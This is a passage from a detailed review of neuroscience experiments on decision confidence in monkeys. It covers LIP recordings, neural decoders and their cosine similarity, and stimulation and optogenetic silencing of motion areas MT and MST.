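This is good evidence that choices and bets depend on shared evidence, but it doesn't single out this model. In *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021) modelled the behaviour of two monkeys in the same task, using a simulated observer that estimates motion strength and direction together. Their observer used all the evidence on every trial, with no bound, and predicted accuracy on the same kind of trial fairly well (90 and 81 per cent of the variance). A separate analysis of the dots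 does favour a bound, because on longer trials chance fluctuations in the motion influenced the monkeys' choices mainly during the first 400 milliseconds, suggesting that the monkeys had often decided by then.

The model's success is the main support for Kiani and Shadlen's view that their mechanism "removes the need to resort to metacognitive explanations". This is an argument from economy, since showing that a simple mechanism is sufficient doesn't rule out others in the brain. Kiani and Shadlen also limit their claim to their own task and leave the question of awareness open.

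### Attention and expected reward

Neuroscientists have also proposed that LIP neurons encode how much attention a location attracts, or how much reward an animal expects from looking there. Each proposal predicts how firing before an opt-out compares with firing before a direction choice.

| What firing might follow | Motion towards the neuron's target | Motion away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, which has moved to the sure bet's location | Lower | Lower |
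| Reward expected from the neuron's target | Lower | Higher |
| Accumulated evidence | Lower | Higher |
| Observed firing before opt-outs | Lower | Higher |

A shift of attention to where the sure bet might appear does not explain these firing rates. It should have lowered firing for both direction targets, but when the motion was away from the neuron's target, firing was higher instead.

Kiani and Shadlen tested the attention explanation more directly with 19 further neurons, whose response fields contained the sure bet's location but neither direction target. That location stayed the same throughout the experiment, so a monkey could have attended to it in advance. Yet these neurons' firing did not change significantly during the motion or the early delay, and what little activity they had did not predict opting out. Once the sure-bet target appeared, their first response was larger before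 opt-outs by a median of 7.7 per cent, and over the rest of the delay their firing came to predict opting out clearly. Nineteen neurons is a small sample for detecting a weak signal, but they are not the only evidence against the attention explanation.

The monkey may also have watched the dots less closely on some trials. That would explain why the evidence was weak, but the weak evidence could still have led the monkey to opt out.

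Expected reward is harder to rule out. Suppose choosing a neuron's target has a 95 per cent chance of producing a drink when the monkey is confident that the dots are moving towards it, and a 5 per cent chance when the monkey is confident that they are moving away. When the monkey is unsure, the chance might be 60 or 40 per cent. A neuron that tracked expected reward would then fire at intermediate rates before opt-outs, as the recorded neurons did.

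Kiani and Shadlen reply that stronger motion raises the expected reward by making a correct answer more likely, but that it barely changed firing just before the offer on trials where the monkey declined the sure bet. An accumulator that stops at a bound would behave like this. By the same reasoning, though, this firing can't be a direct measure of the probability of being correct. The brain would have to combine the firing with elapsed time to get that probability, as their model does.

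Kiani and Shadlen concede that subjective expected value, the reward the animal expects, is equivalent to certainty in this task. Because the reward for a correct answer is fixed, the expected reward is proportional to the probability of being correct. Separating the two would require changing the size of the reward while keeping the motion the same. A neuron's firing would then change if it encoded expected reward, but not if it encoded only the probability of being correct.

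Reward certainly affects the choice to opt out. In Khalvati and colleagues' model, a monkey opts out when its confidence falls below the value of the sure bet relative to a correct answer. The relative values that best fitted the two monkeys were 0.63 and 0.59, well below the roughly 0.8 expected from the drinks alone. On this account, the monkeys risked an answer on many trials where an animal that only maximised its drink would have taken the sure bet. Opting out therefore depends on the animal's taste for risk as well as its confidence, and a change in the opt-out rate could come from either.

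### Learning when to opt out

A monkey might also have learned by trial and error that the sure bet earns more reward on average on certain kinds of trial. In *The comparative study of metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008) warn that experiments are open to this explanation when they directly reward an animal for responding that it is uncertain. This task did so, since every opt-out earned a drink. Smith and colleagues also point out that animals may avoid difficult stimuli because those stimuli have led to errors, without monitoring any uncertainty.

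The trials with identical dots rule out the simplest associative explanation, that the monkey associates the sure bet with the look of the display. But an animal can also learn to associate a response with an internal state. Insabato, Pannunzi and Deco (*Neural correlates of metacognition*, 2016) argue that an animal could use very simple associations of this kind to solve both the older opt-out tasks and postdecision wagering.

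An observer can use the sure bet to improve its accuracy by treating the task as having three categories: left, right, and something in between, such as "flickering". Take the one-sample observer from signal detection theory, with an average of +1 for rightward motion and unit noise. It answers "right" if the sample is above 0.5, "left" if it is below −0.5, and takes the sure bet otherwise. Without the sure bet, it would be correct on 84 per cent of trials. With it, the observer opts out on 24 per cent of trials and is correct on 91 per cent of the rest. The improvement would remain if identical stimuli were replayed, yet the observer never calculates a probability of being correct.

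*Multiple Choice Neurodynamical Model of the Uncertain Option Task* (Insabato, Pannunzi and Deco, 2017) implements the same idea in a simulated network of 1,000 spiking neurons. Separate pools of neurons represent left, right and the sure bet, and they compete by inhibiting one another. The left and right pools receive the motion evidence. If one of them is firing strongly when the sure-bet target appears, it suppresses the sure-bet pool. Otherwise, the sure-bet pool can win. The two direction pools tend to have similar firing rates on trials that would otherwise end in an error, so many of these trials end in opt-outs.

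Insabato and colleagues adjusted the network to match accuracy on trials without the sure bet and the frequency of opt-outs. Without further adjustment, the network also reproduced the higher accuracy on trials where the monkey declined the bet, as well as the intermediate firing. Although the match is qualitative and was best for a limited range of input strengths, it weakens two of the inferences Kiani and Shadlen drew from their recordings.

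They took the intermediate firing as evidence against a decision process that settles into one of a few stable states, called attractors. The network is such a process, but for some inputs it has an additional, undecided state in which both direction pools fire at similar rates. They also saw no sign in the 19 neurons that the monkeys treated the task as a choice among three options. In the network, the sure-bet pool receives no input until its target appears, so it is nearly silent before then. The early silence of the 19 neurons therefore fits a three-way choice that starts late.

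Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal metacognition*, argue that associative mechanisms poorly explain some important results in animal metacognition research. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes experiments in which animals transferred the opt-out response to new tasks, or received all their rewards and penalties only after a block of several trials. These controls make it much harder for animals to learn which stimuli call for an opt-out. They can't establish how Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys solved the dots task, because that experiment gave immediate rewards and did not test transfer.

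The two sides nearly agree on the mechanism. Kiani and Shadlen suggest that the monkey could learn when to take the sure bet by associating LIP activity with reward. They describe the monkey as learning to use "certainty", whereas Insabato and colleagues see only a choice among three responses. The recordings can't show which description is better, because both allow the same evidence to determine the direction choice and the opt-out.

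### The choice nobody sees

When a monkey opts out, it doesn't report a direction, so the experimenter can't tell which direction it favored or whether it was about to answer correctly. Kiani and Shadlen therefore had to sort opt-out trials by the direction of the motion instead of by the monkey's choice, and they needed a test of variance to rule out a mixture of trials in which the monkey favored different directions.

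Averages can recover part of what is missing. Suppose that offering the sure bet has no effect on the accuracy of the underlying judgement. Let P(C) be accuracy when there is no sure bet, P(W) the probability of declining the bet when it is available, and P(C|W) accuracy on those trials. Insabato and colleagues show that the probability of opting out when the answer would have been correct is

[P(C) − P(C|W) × P(W)] / P(C)

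For the three-category observer, the opt-out rate is (0.841 − 0.912 × 0.758)/0.841, or 0.18, on would-be correct trials and 0.58 on would-be errors. The observer therefore opts out about three times as often when it would have been wrong, though it has no separate means of detecting errors. The calculation gives only overall rates and can't identify which individual trials would have been errors, so researchers can't compare LIP firing on those trials with firing on would-be correct trials.

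The design also never pairs low confidence with a known choice. When the sure bet is offered, the monkey reports a direction only if it is confident enough to decline the bet, so the low-confidence trials have no reported direction. An opt-out could therefore mean "my answer is probably wrong" or merely "the motion is unclear".

A change of mind during the delay would be invisible too, because a monkey that revised its judgement while waiting would look only at the new target or take the sure bet. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, describe an experiment by Resulaj and others in which people answered by moving a handle to one of two targets about 20 centimetres away. The dots disappeared as soon as the movement began, but people sometimes veered to the other target, more often correcting a wrong answer than abandoning a right one. They were evidently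 still processing evidence that had arrived just before they moved.

Yeung and Summerfield use such findings to argue that confidence depends partly on processing after the decision, and they note that LIP firing during the delay independently helped predict the bet. This is a fair challenge to any account in which confidence is fixed when the motion ends. But the monkey had not yet answered during the delay, so the firing could just as easily reflect late evidence, or noise in remembering the evidence, as a judgement about a completed choice.

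They also object that a model that computes confidence from the evidence at the moment of choice can't explain why people are more confident when correct than when wrong, even at the same difficulty. This is true if the model ignores time and tracks a single total that always stops at the same bound. But Kiani and Shadlen's model uses time, and many of its decisions end below the bound because the dots disappear first, so the objection is much weaker against it.

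### Which kinds of distinctness the recordings address

The recordings are most informative about where confidence is represented. The LIP neurons whose firing predicted the direction choice also predicted opting out, so there was no sign of a separate set of cells for confidence within LIP. Kiani and Shadlen suggest that LIP passes information about certainty to areas that anticipate reward, and their data don't rule out a separate confidence signal in those areas.

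LIP firing clearly contains more than the choice of left or right, since its distance from the middle level predicts the bet. It is harder to tell whether the firing contains anything about confidence beyond the full decision variable, because the experimenters had no independent measure of that variable and estimated it from the same neurons. They were also predicting the monkey's bets, which are only an indirect guide to whether it would have been correct. Estimating the decision variable on a single trial requires recording from many neurons at once, as Zylberberg and Shadlen later did.

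The opt-out data provide almost no evidence about whether the neural signal is about the decision or about the dots. Telling these apart would require trials on which the choice and the evidence disagree, together with a measure of confidence in that choice. The opt-out task can't supply both, because an animal that takes the sure bet never makes a choice about the dots.

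## Recordings from many parietal neurons at once

Probes with hundreds of electrical contacts let researchers estimate the decision variable on single trials. They can then test whether LIP activity predicts errors better than that variable alone does.

Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, used one of these probes to record between 54 and 203 LIP neurons at once. Two monkeys completed 17,826 trials of the reaction-time version of the dots task over eight sessions. On each trial, a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rose and fell as the monkey watched the dots, and its variance grew over time much as expected from noisy accumulation. The sum also helped to predict the choice and the response time.

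Most of this signal came from the roughly one neuron in seven whose response field covered the left choice target, opposite the recorded hemisphere. Averaging the firing of these target neurons gave nearly the same result as more elaborate weightings. The average is a reasonable estimate of the decision variable on a single trial, or at least of the evidence for choosing left.

Zylberberg and Shadlen reanalysed the recordings to test whether the target neurons also predict if the choice will be correct. In the race model, these neurons belong to the winning accumulator when the monkey chooses left and to the losing one when it chooses right.

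### Predicting errors before the eye movement

A decoder is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict something from neural activity. Zylberberg and Shadlen used

log odds of being correct = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ

where s₁ is the first neuron's spike count, measured in standard deviations from its average, and b₁ is the weight the decoder gives it. They counted spikes over 100 milliseconds, ending 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. They fitted a separate decoder for each session and each choice, and tested it on trials they had left out of the fit.

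They scored the decoder by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct trial a higher value than a randomly chosen error. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The decoder scored 0.72 for left choices. Another decoder, trained on the same neurons to predict whether the monkey would choose left or right, scored 0.96.

The highest possible score is lower for predicting errors than for predicting choices. Neural activity could in principle predict the monkey's choice perfectly, because the choice is the monkey's own behaviour. But some errors happen because noise strongly favours the wrong direction, and the evidence in the brain then resembles the evidence behind a good decision. Even the ideal one-sample observer from signal detection theory, with a mean of 1 and unit noise, would score only 0.80 when predicting its own errors.

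The prediction didn't just reflect small differences in where the monkey looked, since a decoder that used eye position before and after the movement scored 0.57. Accuracy also didn't clearly become decodable later than the choice. The choice could be decoded about 165 milliseconds after the dots appeared and accuracy after about 187 milliseconds, a difference well within the margin of error.

These monkeys were not trained to report their confidence and never did so. Zylberberg and Shadlen therefore compared the decoder's output with the ratings of people who had reported direction and confidence together in an earlier experiment by van den Berg and others. They classed the highest 61 per cent of the decoder's values as "high confidence", to match one participant's share of high-confidence ratings. Like the ratings, the decoder's values were higher for correct choices, strong motion and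 fast responses, and they rose with motion strength even on errors.

Some of this resemblance is almost automatic for any signal that predicts accuracy. Such a signal will be higher on correct trials, and will tend to be higher when the motion is strong or the response is fast, because those trials are usually correct. The rise with motion strength on errors is more informative, because training a decoder only to separate correct choices from errors would not obviously produce it.

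Even a perfect match with human ratings would not show that the monkey's brain uses the signal. Zylberberg and Shadlen acknowledge this, but point out that a linear signal is easy for other brain areas to read, and that LIP probably sends them important information just before an eye movement. Both points make it more plausible that the brain does use the signal, but testing this would require measuring or changing behaviour that depends on confidence.

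### How information survives a fixed average

The target neurons predict accuracy at this point in the trial, which is surprising because their average firing reaches about the same level before every look to the left, regardless of motion strength or response time. Those two variables strongly predict accuracy, so a signal that no longer varies with either should predict it poorly.

The explanation is that individual neurons don't all reach the same level. Zylberberg and Shadlen measured how each neuron's firing just before the eye movement depended on motion, response time and choice. They also used a clustering algorithm to sort the neurons into three groups.

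| Group | Firing just before a look to the left | Effect of a brief pulse of extra motion | What it predicts best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher after strong motion and fast decisions | Fades very quickly | Accuracy |
| 2 | Nearly the same on every trial | Fades over a few tenths of a second | Choice |
| 3 | Higher after slow decisions | Persists | Accuracy |

Suppose that on a quick, easy trial the three groups fire at 30, 25 and 20 spikes per second, and on a slow, difficult one at 20, 25 and 30. The average is 25 on both trials, but another brain area could tell them apart by subtracting group 3's rate from group 1's, which gives +10 on the easy trial and −10 on the difficult one.

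The real neurons behaved similarly. Choices were more often correct when group 1 fired more and group 3 fired less. A decoder given only the average firing of each of these two groups predicted accuracy as well as one given every target neuron separately. Population activity just before the eye movement also separated fast decisions from slow ones, with an AUC of 0.85.

The neurons' sensitivity to motion strength varied continuously, and Zylberberg and Shadlen divided them into three groups for convenience, so the groups are not distinct types of cell. The groups also had similar activity when the monkeys remembered a target's location or passively watched moving dots, so the differences between them seem to depend on making a decision.

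The three groups may differ because their neurons retain evidence for different lengths of time. Group 1 resembles the neurons that respond to the motion at each moment, while groups 2 and 3 accumulate evidence from the motion. Fluctuations in group 1 predicted later fluctuations in the other two groups, which is consistent with evidence passing from neurons that retain it briefly to neurons that retain it longer. The pulse experiment gives weaker support for this ordering. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the neurons, the effect of the pulse faded faster in group 1 than in group 2 in 86.8 per cent of the samples, which is below the usual standard for statistical reliability.

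The population therefore carries information about accuracy that is no longer present in its average firing. But this information seems to consist mainly of motion strength and elapsed time, which an observer with no access to its own decision process would also use to estimate its chance of being right.

The decoder's output also depends on what the monkey expects. In older recordings by Hanks and others, one direction was correct on 80 per cent of trials in some blocks. Zylberberg and Shadlen decoded accuracy from the single neuron recorded in each of those sessions and found that predicted accuracy was higher when the monkey chose the likelier target. This held at every motion strength, for both correct choices and errors.

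A good estimate of confidence should take these odds into account, so the result strengthens the case that LIP could supply one. However, the odds still describe which way the dots tend to move. A monkey that chooses the likelier target also has more reason to expect a drink, and Zylberberg and Shadlen could not separate confidence from expected reward.

### The winning and losing accumulators

The balance-of-evidence hypothesis assumes that only the losing accumulator's final level varies. If so, neurons on the losing side should predict accuracy better than neurons on the winning side just before the eye movement.

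Zylberberg and Shadlen found the opposite. The target neurons predicted accuracy better when they were on the winning side than when they were on the losing side (p = 0.008 across the eight sessions). The decoder also reproduced the pattern of human confidence without using the losing side's activity level or a separate measure of time.

This is strong evidence against the assumption that the winning side retains no graded information. A model's accumulator is a single number, but a population of neurons can reach the same average on every trial while the individual neurons differ in ways that depend on the trial.

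The evidence that the losing side plays no role in confidence is weaker. The comparison shows how much information a linear decoder can recover from each side, not how much the brain uses. Also, firing rates can't fall below zero, so the losing side's activity may look much the same whether it is far behind or very far behind. A fuller test would be to record both sides at once and check whether adding the losing side improves the prediction.

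### What the angle between two decoders can show

A decoder's weights can be drawn as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each neuron. This arrow is called a coding direction, because the decoder reads its quantity along it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two coding directions, a and b, line up:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In Zylberberg and Shadlen's data, the absolute cosine between the choice direction and the accuracy direction averaged only 0.25.

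It is tempting to conclude that LIP has one signal for the choice and an independent one for confidence. But a low cosine can arise when both come from exactly the same evidence. Suppose one pool of neurons, R, fires in proportion to V when V is positive and is silent otherwise. Another pool, L, fires in proportion to the size of V when V is negative. Then

V = R − L and |V| = R + L

The sign of V determines the choice, so the choice decoder has weights of (1, −1). The chance of being correct depends on the size of V, so the confidence decoder has weights of (1, 1). The cosine between the two weight vectors is (1 × 1 − 1 × 1)/2 = 0, even though both decoders use the same neurons and depend only on V.

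A linear decoder trained on left and right choices together has to find a direction like (1, 1), because it can't use V itself to separate correct trials from errors. Suppose V is equally likely to be −3, −1, +1 or +3, and the choice is correct 95 per cent of the time when V is ±3 and 73 per cent of the time when V is ±1. The average of V is then zero on both correct trials and errors, because the values for left and right choices cancel.

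Fitting the accuracy decoder separately for each choice removes this problem. Among right choices, V averages about 2.1 on correct trials and 1.3 on errors, so the decoder should give V a positive weight. Among left choices, the weight should be negative. If every neuron's firing were proportional to V, plus independent noise, the cosine between the decoder's direction and the choice direction would be close to 1 for right choices and −1 for left. In the example with two pools, the cosines would be about 0.71 and −0.71.

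Zylberberg and Shadlen fitted their accuracy decoders to each choice separately, and only their choice decoder used both. Cancellation between left and right therefore can't explain why their cosine was so low. (The same check applies to linear probes trained on language models.)

The bound can explain much of this result. The target neurons' average firing hardly varies just before a look to the left, so it can't separate correct choices from errors. The accuracy decoder therefore has to use differences between neurons. With the three invented groups above, the average has weights of (1, 1, 1) and the useful subtraction has weights of (1, 0, −1). The cosine between them is zero, even if nothing in the subtraction is a signal about the decision.

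The cosine is also imprecise. For n neurons, two unrelated directions have an average absolute cosine of roughly √(2/(πn)). This is about 0.2 for the sessions here, which had between 9 and 34 target neurons each, so the observed 0.25 is close to what unrelated directions would give. But noise in the estimated weights also pulls a cosine towards that level. If the estimation error in each decoder were as large as the true weights, two decoders for an identical signal would have a cosine of only about 0.5. The accuracy decoder is especially prone to estimation error because it has to learn from incorrect choices, which are a minority of trials. Comparing accuracy decoders fitted to separate halves of the data would show how high the cosine could have been.

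A decoder's weights do not directly show what each neuron encodes. If one neuron carries a signal plus some noise, and a second carries only the same noise, the best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so it gives a large weight to a neuron that carries no signal.

A more direct test is to read the population's activity along the choice direction and measure how well the result predicts accuracy. The score was 0.57, much lower than along the accuracy direction. So at the end of a decision, LIP holds information about accuracy that is mostly missing from the signal that best predicts the choice. In that sense the confidence signal is distinct in information. It is not clearly distinct in location, since Zylberberg and Shadlen think all the target neurons contribute to the choice. Its apparent components also give little reason to think it is distinct in content.

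The difference between the sign and the size of the evidence also matters earlier in the visual system. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2025) recorded from many neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input, while monkeys judged the orientation of ambiguous patterns and reported their confidence. Nonlinear decoders predicted confidence from V1 activity better than linear decoders did, but they predicted the choice no better.

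A weighted sum of firing rates is enough to sort patterns into two categories, because only its sign matters. Confidence depends on the sum's size and reliability, which a linear decoder can't compute in general, so a later stage would have to transform V1 activity nonlinearly to obtain it. But taking an absolute value is also nonlinear, so the result doesn't require the later stage to represent the decision.

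### Monkeys that report a choice and a bet together

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch (2025), in *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, had monkeys report their confidence on every trial. Each side of the screen had two targets, one for a high bet and one for a low bet, so a single eye movement indicated both the direction and the bet. According to their 2024 preprint, *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, a correct high bet earned more juice than a correct low bet, while a wrong high bet brought a two- to three-second delay. A wrong low bet had no penalty.

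A low bet still shows which direction the monkey chose, unlike the sure bet in the opt-out task. Accuracy on low bets was well above chance, so these choices were not random guesses. The monkeys were more accurate when they bet high, even when the dots were identical, and they usually bet high less often after slow decisions.

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch compared two explanations of this behaviour. In their serial model, one accumulator determines the choice of direction, and further evidence then accumulates towards another pair of bounds to determine the bet. In their parallel model, as in Kiani and colleagues' model, accumulators race, and the bet depends on the losing accumulator's level and the elapsed time.

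The parallel model had the better Bayesian information criterion in both monkeys, by about 55,000 and 90,000 points. The serial model also wrongly predicted that the monkeys would bet high less often on errors when the motion was stronger, because the later evidence would show that the choice was wrong, but they bet high more often.

These results count against a strict sequence in which confidence begins to form only after the choice is complete. They don't exclude a mixed model, in which choice and confidence develop together and confidence continues to develop afterwards. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch did not fit such a model. On a small number of trials, the monkeys made a second eye movement almost immediately and changed their choice of direction, their bet, or both, so some processing evidently continued after the initial choice.

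The parallel model is a balance-of-evidence model with elapsed time added, so its success supports the kind of account that Zylberberg and Shadlen's recordings are evidence against. The results are easier to reconcile if the model describes what confidence depends on rather than which neurons provide the information. Bets could vary as if the brain had used the losing accumulator and elapsed time, even if it got equivalent information from differences among neurons on the winning side.

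The preprint reports recordings from 407 LIP neurons, with an average of 14 in each session. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch trained one decoder to predict the monkey's choice of direction and another to predict its bet. Both rose above chance about 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared. While the monkey was deliberating, the strength of the choice prediction was most closely related to the predicted bet at the same moment. Their timing differed only around the eye movement, when the choice prediction peaked just before the movement and the bet prediction peaked about 100 milliseconds after it.

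On zero-coherence trials, when the dots gave no net evidence, the choice decoder also made stronger predictions when the bet decoder predicted a high bet. One would expect this if the strength of a single, randomly varying decision variable influenced both signals.

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch tested whether different neurons were responsible for the choice and the bet by comparing each neuron's absolute weight in the two decoders. The weights were weakly but statistically reliably correlated, at 0.18 in one monkey and 0.21 in the other. The distribution of differences between the weights had one peak rather than two, so there was no sign of separate groups of neurons for choices and bets.

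These correlations look similar to Zylberberg and Shadlen's cosine of 0.25, but they measure whether the same neurons have large weights, positive or negative, in both decoders, while the cosine measures whether the decoders combine the neurons in the same way. Suppose four neurons have choice weights of 3, −3, 1 and −1, and bet weights of 3, 3, 1 and 1. The correlation between the sizes of the weights is 1, but the cosine between the decoders is zero.

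A more serious difficulty is that each bet had a fixed place on the screen, so LIP activity that predicts the bet could simply be predicting where the eyes will go. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch reply that the activity showed the statistical signs of noisy accumulation, which simple movement planning would not produce. These signs are good evidence that information about the dots shaped the activity, but a developing plan to look at the high-bet target could also produce them. The experiment therefore links LIP activity to confident behaviour without establishing that LIP would represent confidence if bets were not tied to locations.

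### Separate neurons for parts of one decision

Signals in different neurons can still come from the same computation. In a September 2026 preprint, *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen separated the end of a decision from its content. Two monkeys watched moving dots and, when they were ready, looked at a blue target unrelated to the dots' direction, which made the dots disappear. The monkeys then followed a moving point back to the centre of the screen and reported the direction with another eye movement.

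A single model, in which evidence accumulates to a bound, explained both when the monkeys stopped and what they chose. It fitted better than a model in which they stopped at a deadline unrelated to the evidence, and better than one with a separate timing process that depended on the strength of the motion but not its direction.

So and colleagues recorded 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions. They trained one decoder to predict whether the monkey was about to stop and another to predict which direction it would report. The cosine between the decoders averaged 0.014 in one monkey and 0.017 in the other, not reliably different from zero. Of the neurons that contributed to at least one decoder, about 14 per cent contributed to both in one monkey and 27 per cent in the other.

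So and colleagues stress that right angles alone would be compatible with a single shared population. They argue for largely separate populations because the overlap between the neurons contributing to each signal was small. That overlap was about what random assignment would produce, which suggests that contributing to one signal has little effect on a neuron's chance of contributing to the other. Their method may also understate the sharing because it sets many weights to exactly zero, so if two neurons carry nearly the same information, a decoder may keep one and drop the other.

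Nevertheless, chance fluctuations in the direction signal predicted later fluctuations in the stopping signal, and this link grew stronger as the decision developed. This suggests to So and colleagues that information passes from one population to the other, although a correlation in time can't establish that it does.

So and colleagues did not measure confidence, but they suggest that LIP recruits a separate population of neurons for each action the monkey uses to report its decision. Their results limit what separate neurons for confidence could show, because those neurons and the ones for the choice could still depend on one accumulation of evidence. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's monkeys reported their choice and their bet in one eye movement, which may be why the two signals were not divided between separate neurons. If the same monkeys had placed their bets with a second eye movement, separate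 neurons might have appeared without any change in how the brain computes confidence.

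## Stimulating and silencing the neurons that supply the evidence

To learn whether a monkey uses the activity that predicts its bets, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the bets change too, because recordings show only that the two are correlated. They have done this mainly in the motion areas, MT and MST, which supply the evidence that LIP accumulates.

### A weak current in the motion areas

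Neurons in MT and MST that prefer the same direction of motion are close together, so a weak electric current can excite many of them at once. Earlier experiments had shown that monkeys choose that direction more often and more quickly when these neurons are stimulated.

In 2014, Fetsch and colleagues used this method to test confidence. They stimulated 32 sites in MT and 31 in MST while two monkeys did 53,134 trials of the opt-out task. On a random half of the trials, they applied the current for about as long as the dots were visible. The experimenters still rewarded the monkeys according to the real motion, so a wrong answer counted as an error even if the current had caused it.

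The monkeys might have opted out more often on stimulated trials, since the current produces activity quite unlike anything vision produces. Or they might have become unusually confident in an answer the current was forcing on them, a possibility Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen raise in a review of this work, *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*.

The current barely changed the overall opt-out rate, which if anything fell slightly. Instead, it changed which trials the monkeys opted out of. If the neurons near the electrode preferred rightward motion, for example, the current made the monkeys opt out less often when the dots moved right and more often when they moved left.

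The monkey opts out most often when it is least sure, so a graph of opt-outs against motion strength, from strong leftward to strong rightward, is shaped like a bell. The current shifted the whole curve to the left. Weak leftward motion became the most uncertain condition because the current roughly cancelled it. The curve for direction choices also shifted left. The effects were much larger at some sites than at others, but the two shifts had a correlation of 0.87 across the 63 sites.

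With the current on, the monkeys were still more accurate when they declined the sure bet. The current also shifted their choices by the same amount whether or not the sure bet was available. Both results suggest that the current changed the evidence rather than directly determining the choice on some trials.

In one of two controls, Fetsch and colleagues also stimulated eight sites in one of the monkeys with a current ten times stronger, which spreads to neurons with many different preferences and so weakens the evidence for either direction. The monkey became less accurate and opted out on 49 per cent of trials instead of 45 per cent. That monkey, at least, could therefore show a general loss of confidence under stimulation, although the weak current didn't cause one.

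In 42 other sessions, the experimenters replaced the current with a real change in coherence, adding 5 to 40 per cent in one direction. Choices and opt-outs shifted together, much as they had with the current.

### Predicting choices from opt-outs

Fetsch and colleagues then tested whether a single decision variable could account for both shifts. They took Kiani and Shadlen's accumulation model, with its fixed mapping from evidence and time to confidence and its criterion for opting out, and tested it in three steps:

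1. They fitted it to choices and opt-outs on trials without the current.
2. They added two parameters for the current, a change in motion strength and a change in noise, and fitted these using only the opt-outs on stimulated trials.
3. They used the result to predict the direction choices on stimulated trials, keeping the mapping and the criterion the same.

The predictions closely matched the monkeys' choices, with or without the sure bet available. In the fitted model, the current had the same effect as about 11 per cent coherence. The researchers also tried a version in which the current could change the criterion for opting out, but the data did not justify the extra parameter.

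Fetsch and colleagues sum up the assumption behind this test by writing that "the brain does not know that it is being stimulated". They mean that the brain maps activity to confidence in the same way whether the current or the dots produced it. This doesn't imply that the monkeys felt nothing unusual. Researchers can train monkeys to detect stimulation in several brain areas, and Fetsch and colleagues could not rule out that theirs detected it.

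If the monkeys detected the current, they didn't use that information. They developed a bias against the direction that the current favoured, but applied it on every trial, including those without the current. A monkey that could tell the two kinds of trial apart would have earned more rewards by correcting only on the stimulated ones.

This bias also affected when the monkeys opted out. On trials without the current, they opted out most often at the motion strength where they chose each direction equally often, which was not exactly zero. In their review, Fetsch and colleagues don't think the monkeys saw motion in a display that had none. They therefore distinguish confidence about the state of the world ("is the motion leftward?") from confidence about whether a choice is appropriate ("should I choose leftward?").

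A first-order model explains this result as well as a second-order signal does. If the bias adds a constant amount to V, and the monkey opts out when V is close to zero, opt-outs will peak where the motion and the bias cancel, even if the monkey doesn't represent its choice.

### More noise but fewer opt-outs

The current made the monkeys about 17 per cent less sensitive to motion, yet they opted out slightly less often when the evidence was most ambiguous. Adding real motion to the display had neither effect, so a change in motion strength doesn't explain them.

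Fetsch and colleagues explain both by supposing that the current also added noise. For example, with no motion and a noise variance of 1, the one-sample observer that opts out when its sample lies between −0.5 and 0.5 does so on 38 per cent of trials. If the variance rises by a quarter and the observer keeps the same rule, it opts out on only 35 per cent, because more samples fall outside that range. The added noise also lowers its accuracy for a motion signal of 1, from 84 to 81 per cent when it has to answer on every trial. The observer therefore becomes more confident but less accurate, as Rahnev and others found in people when they applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex.

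An observer that accurately monitored its own noise on each trial would be less confident when the noise increased. The monkeys' behaviour is therefore evidence against this kind of monitoring, at least for noise with no visible cause. It doesn't contradict Boundy-Singer and colleagues' finding that people take reliability into account, because those participants could see that some patterns were fainter than others.

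### Silencing MT with light

Stimulation shows that activity in the motion areas can change confidence, but not that confidence normally depends on it. To test that, researchers have to silence the neurons. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used a virus to make MT neurons produce a protein that suppresses their firing under red light. Two monkeys did the opt-out task over 23 sessions, with the light switched on during half of the trials.

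The light reduced activity around the recording site by a third on average, though this varied a lot between trials. When the reduction exceeded about 45 per cent, the monkeys' choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1 per cent coherence, and their opt-outs shifted the same way by 2.9 per cent. Stimulation had shifted both in the opposite direction.

They did not last, as the following table shows. The first two rows come from the ten sessions with more than 800 trials, and the last two from the first 500 trials of every session.

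| Trials | Shift in choices (% coherence) | Shift in opt-outs (% coherence) |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 in the session | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Later in the session | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Dots visible for less than about 350 ms | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Dots visible for longer | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The light suppressed the neurons at least as strongly late in a session as early on, so the change probably happened in the circuits that use MT's output. Rewards don't easily explain the change, because the monkeys earned about 4 per cent more on trials with the light. It is especially puzzling that the light changed behaviour only on short trials, because long and short trials came in random order and the light suppressed early activity equally on both.

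Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later circuits may register the suppressed activity as abnormal or unreliable and rely on other evidence instead. If so, the brain responds to some disturbances of its evidence, though it did not in the stimulation experiment, where the effects persisted. But a circuit could give less weight to an unusual input without representing that input as unreliable.

The effects on choices and opt-outs faded in similar ways, as expected if both depended on the same evidence. However, the effect on opt-outs seemed to disappear sooner and then briefly reverse, and the effect on choices tended to be larger when the sure bet wasn't available. These differences were small and not statistically reliable, but the researchers take them as a hint that the evidence for choice and the evidence for confidence might be partly separable. With shifts of only a few per cent coherence,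 the experiment could easily have missed a moderate separation, so it is a weaker test of the link between choice and confidence than the stimulation experiment.

### What a joint shift can show

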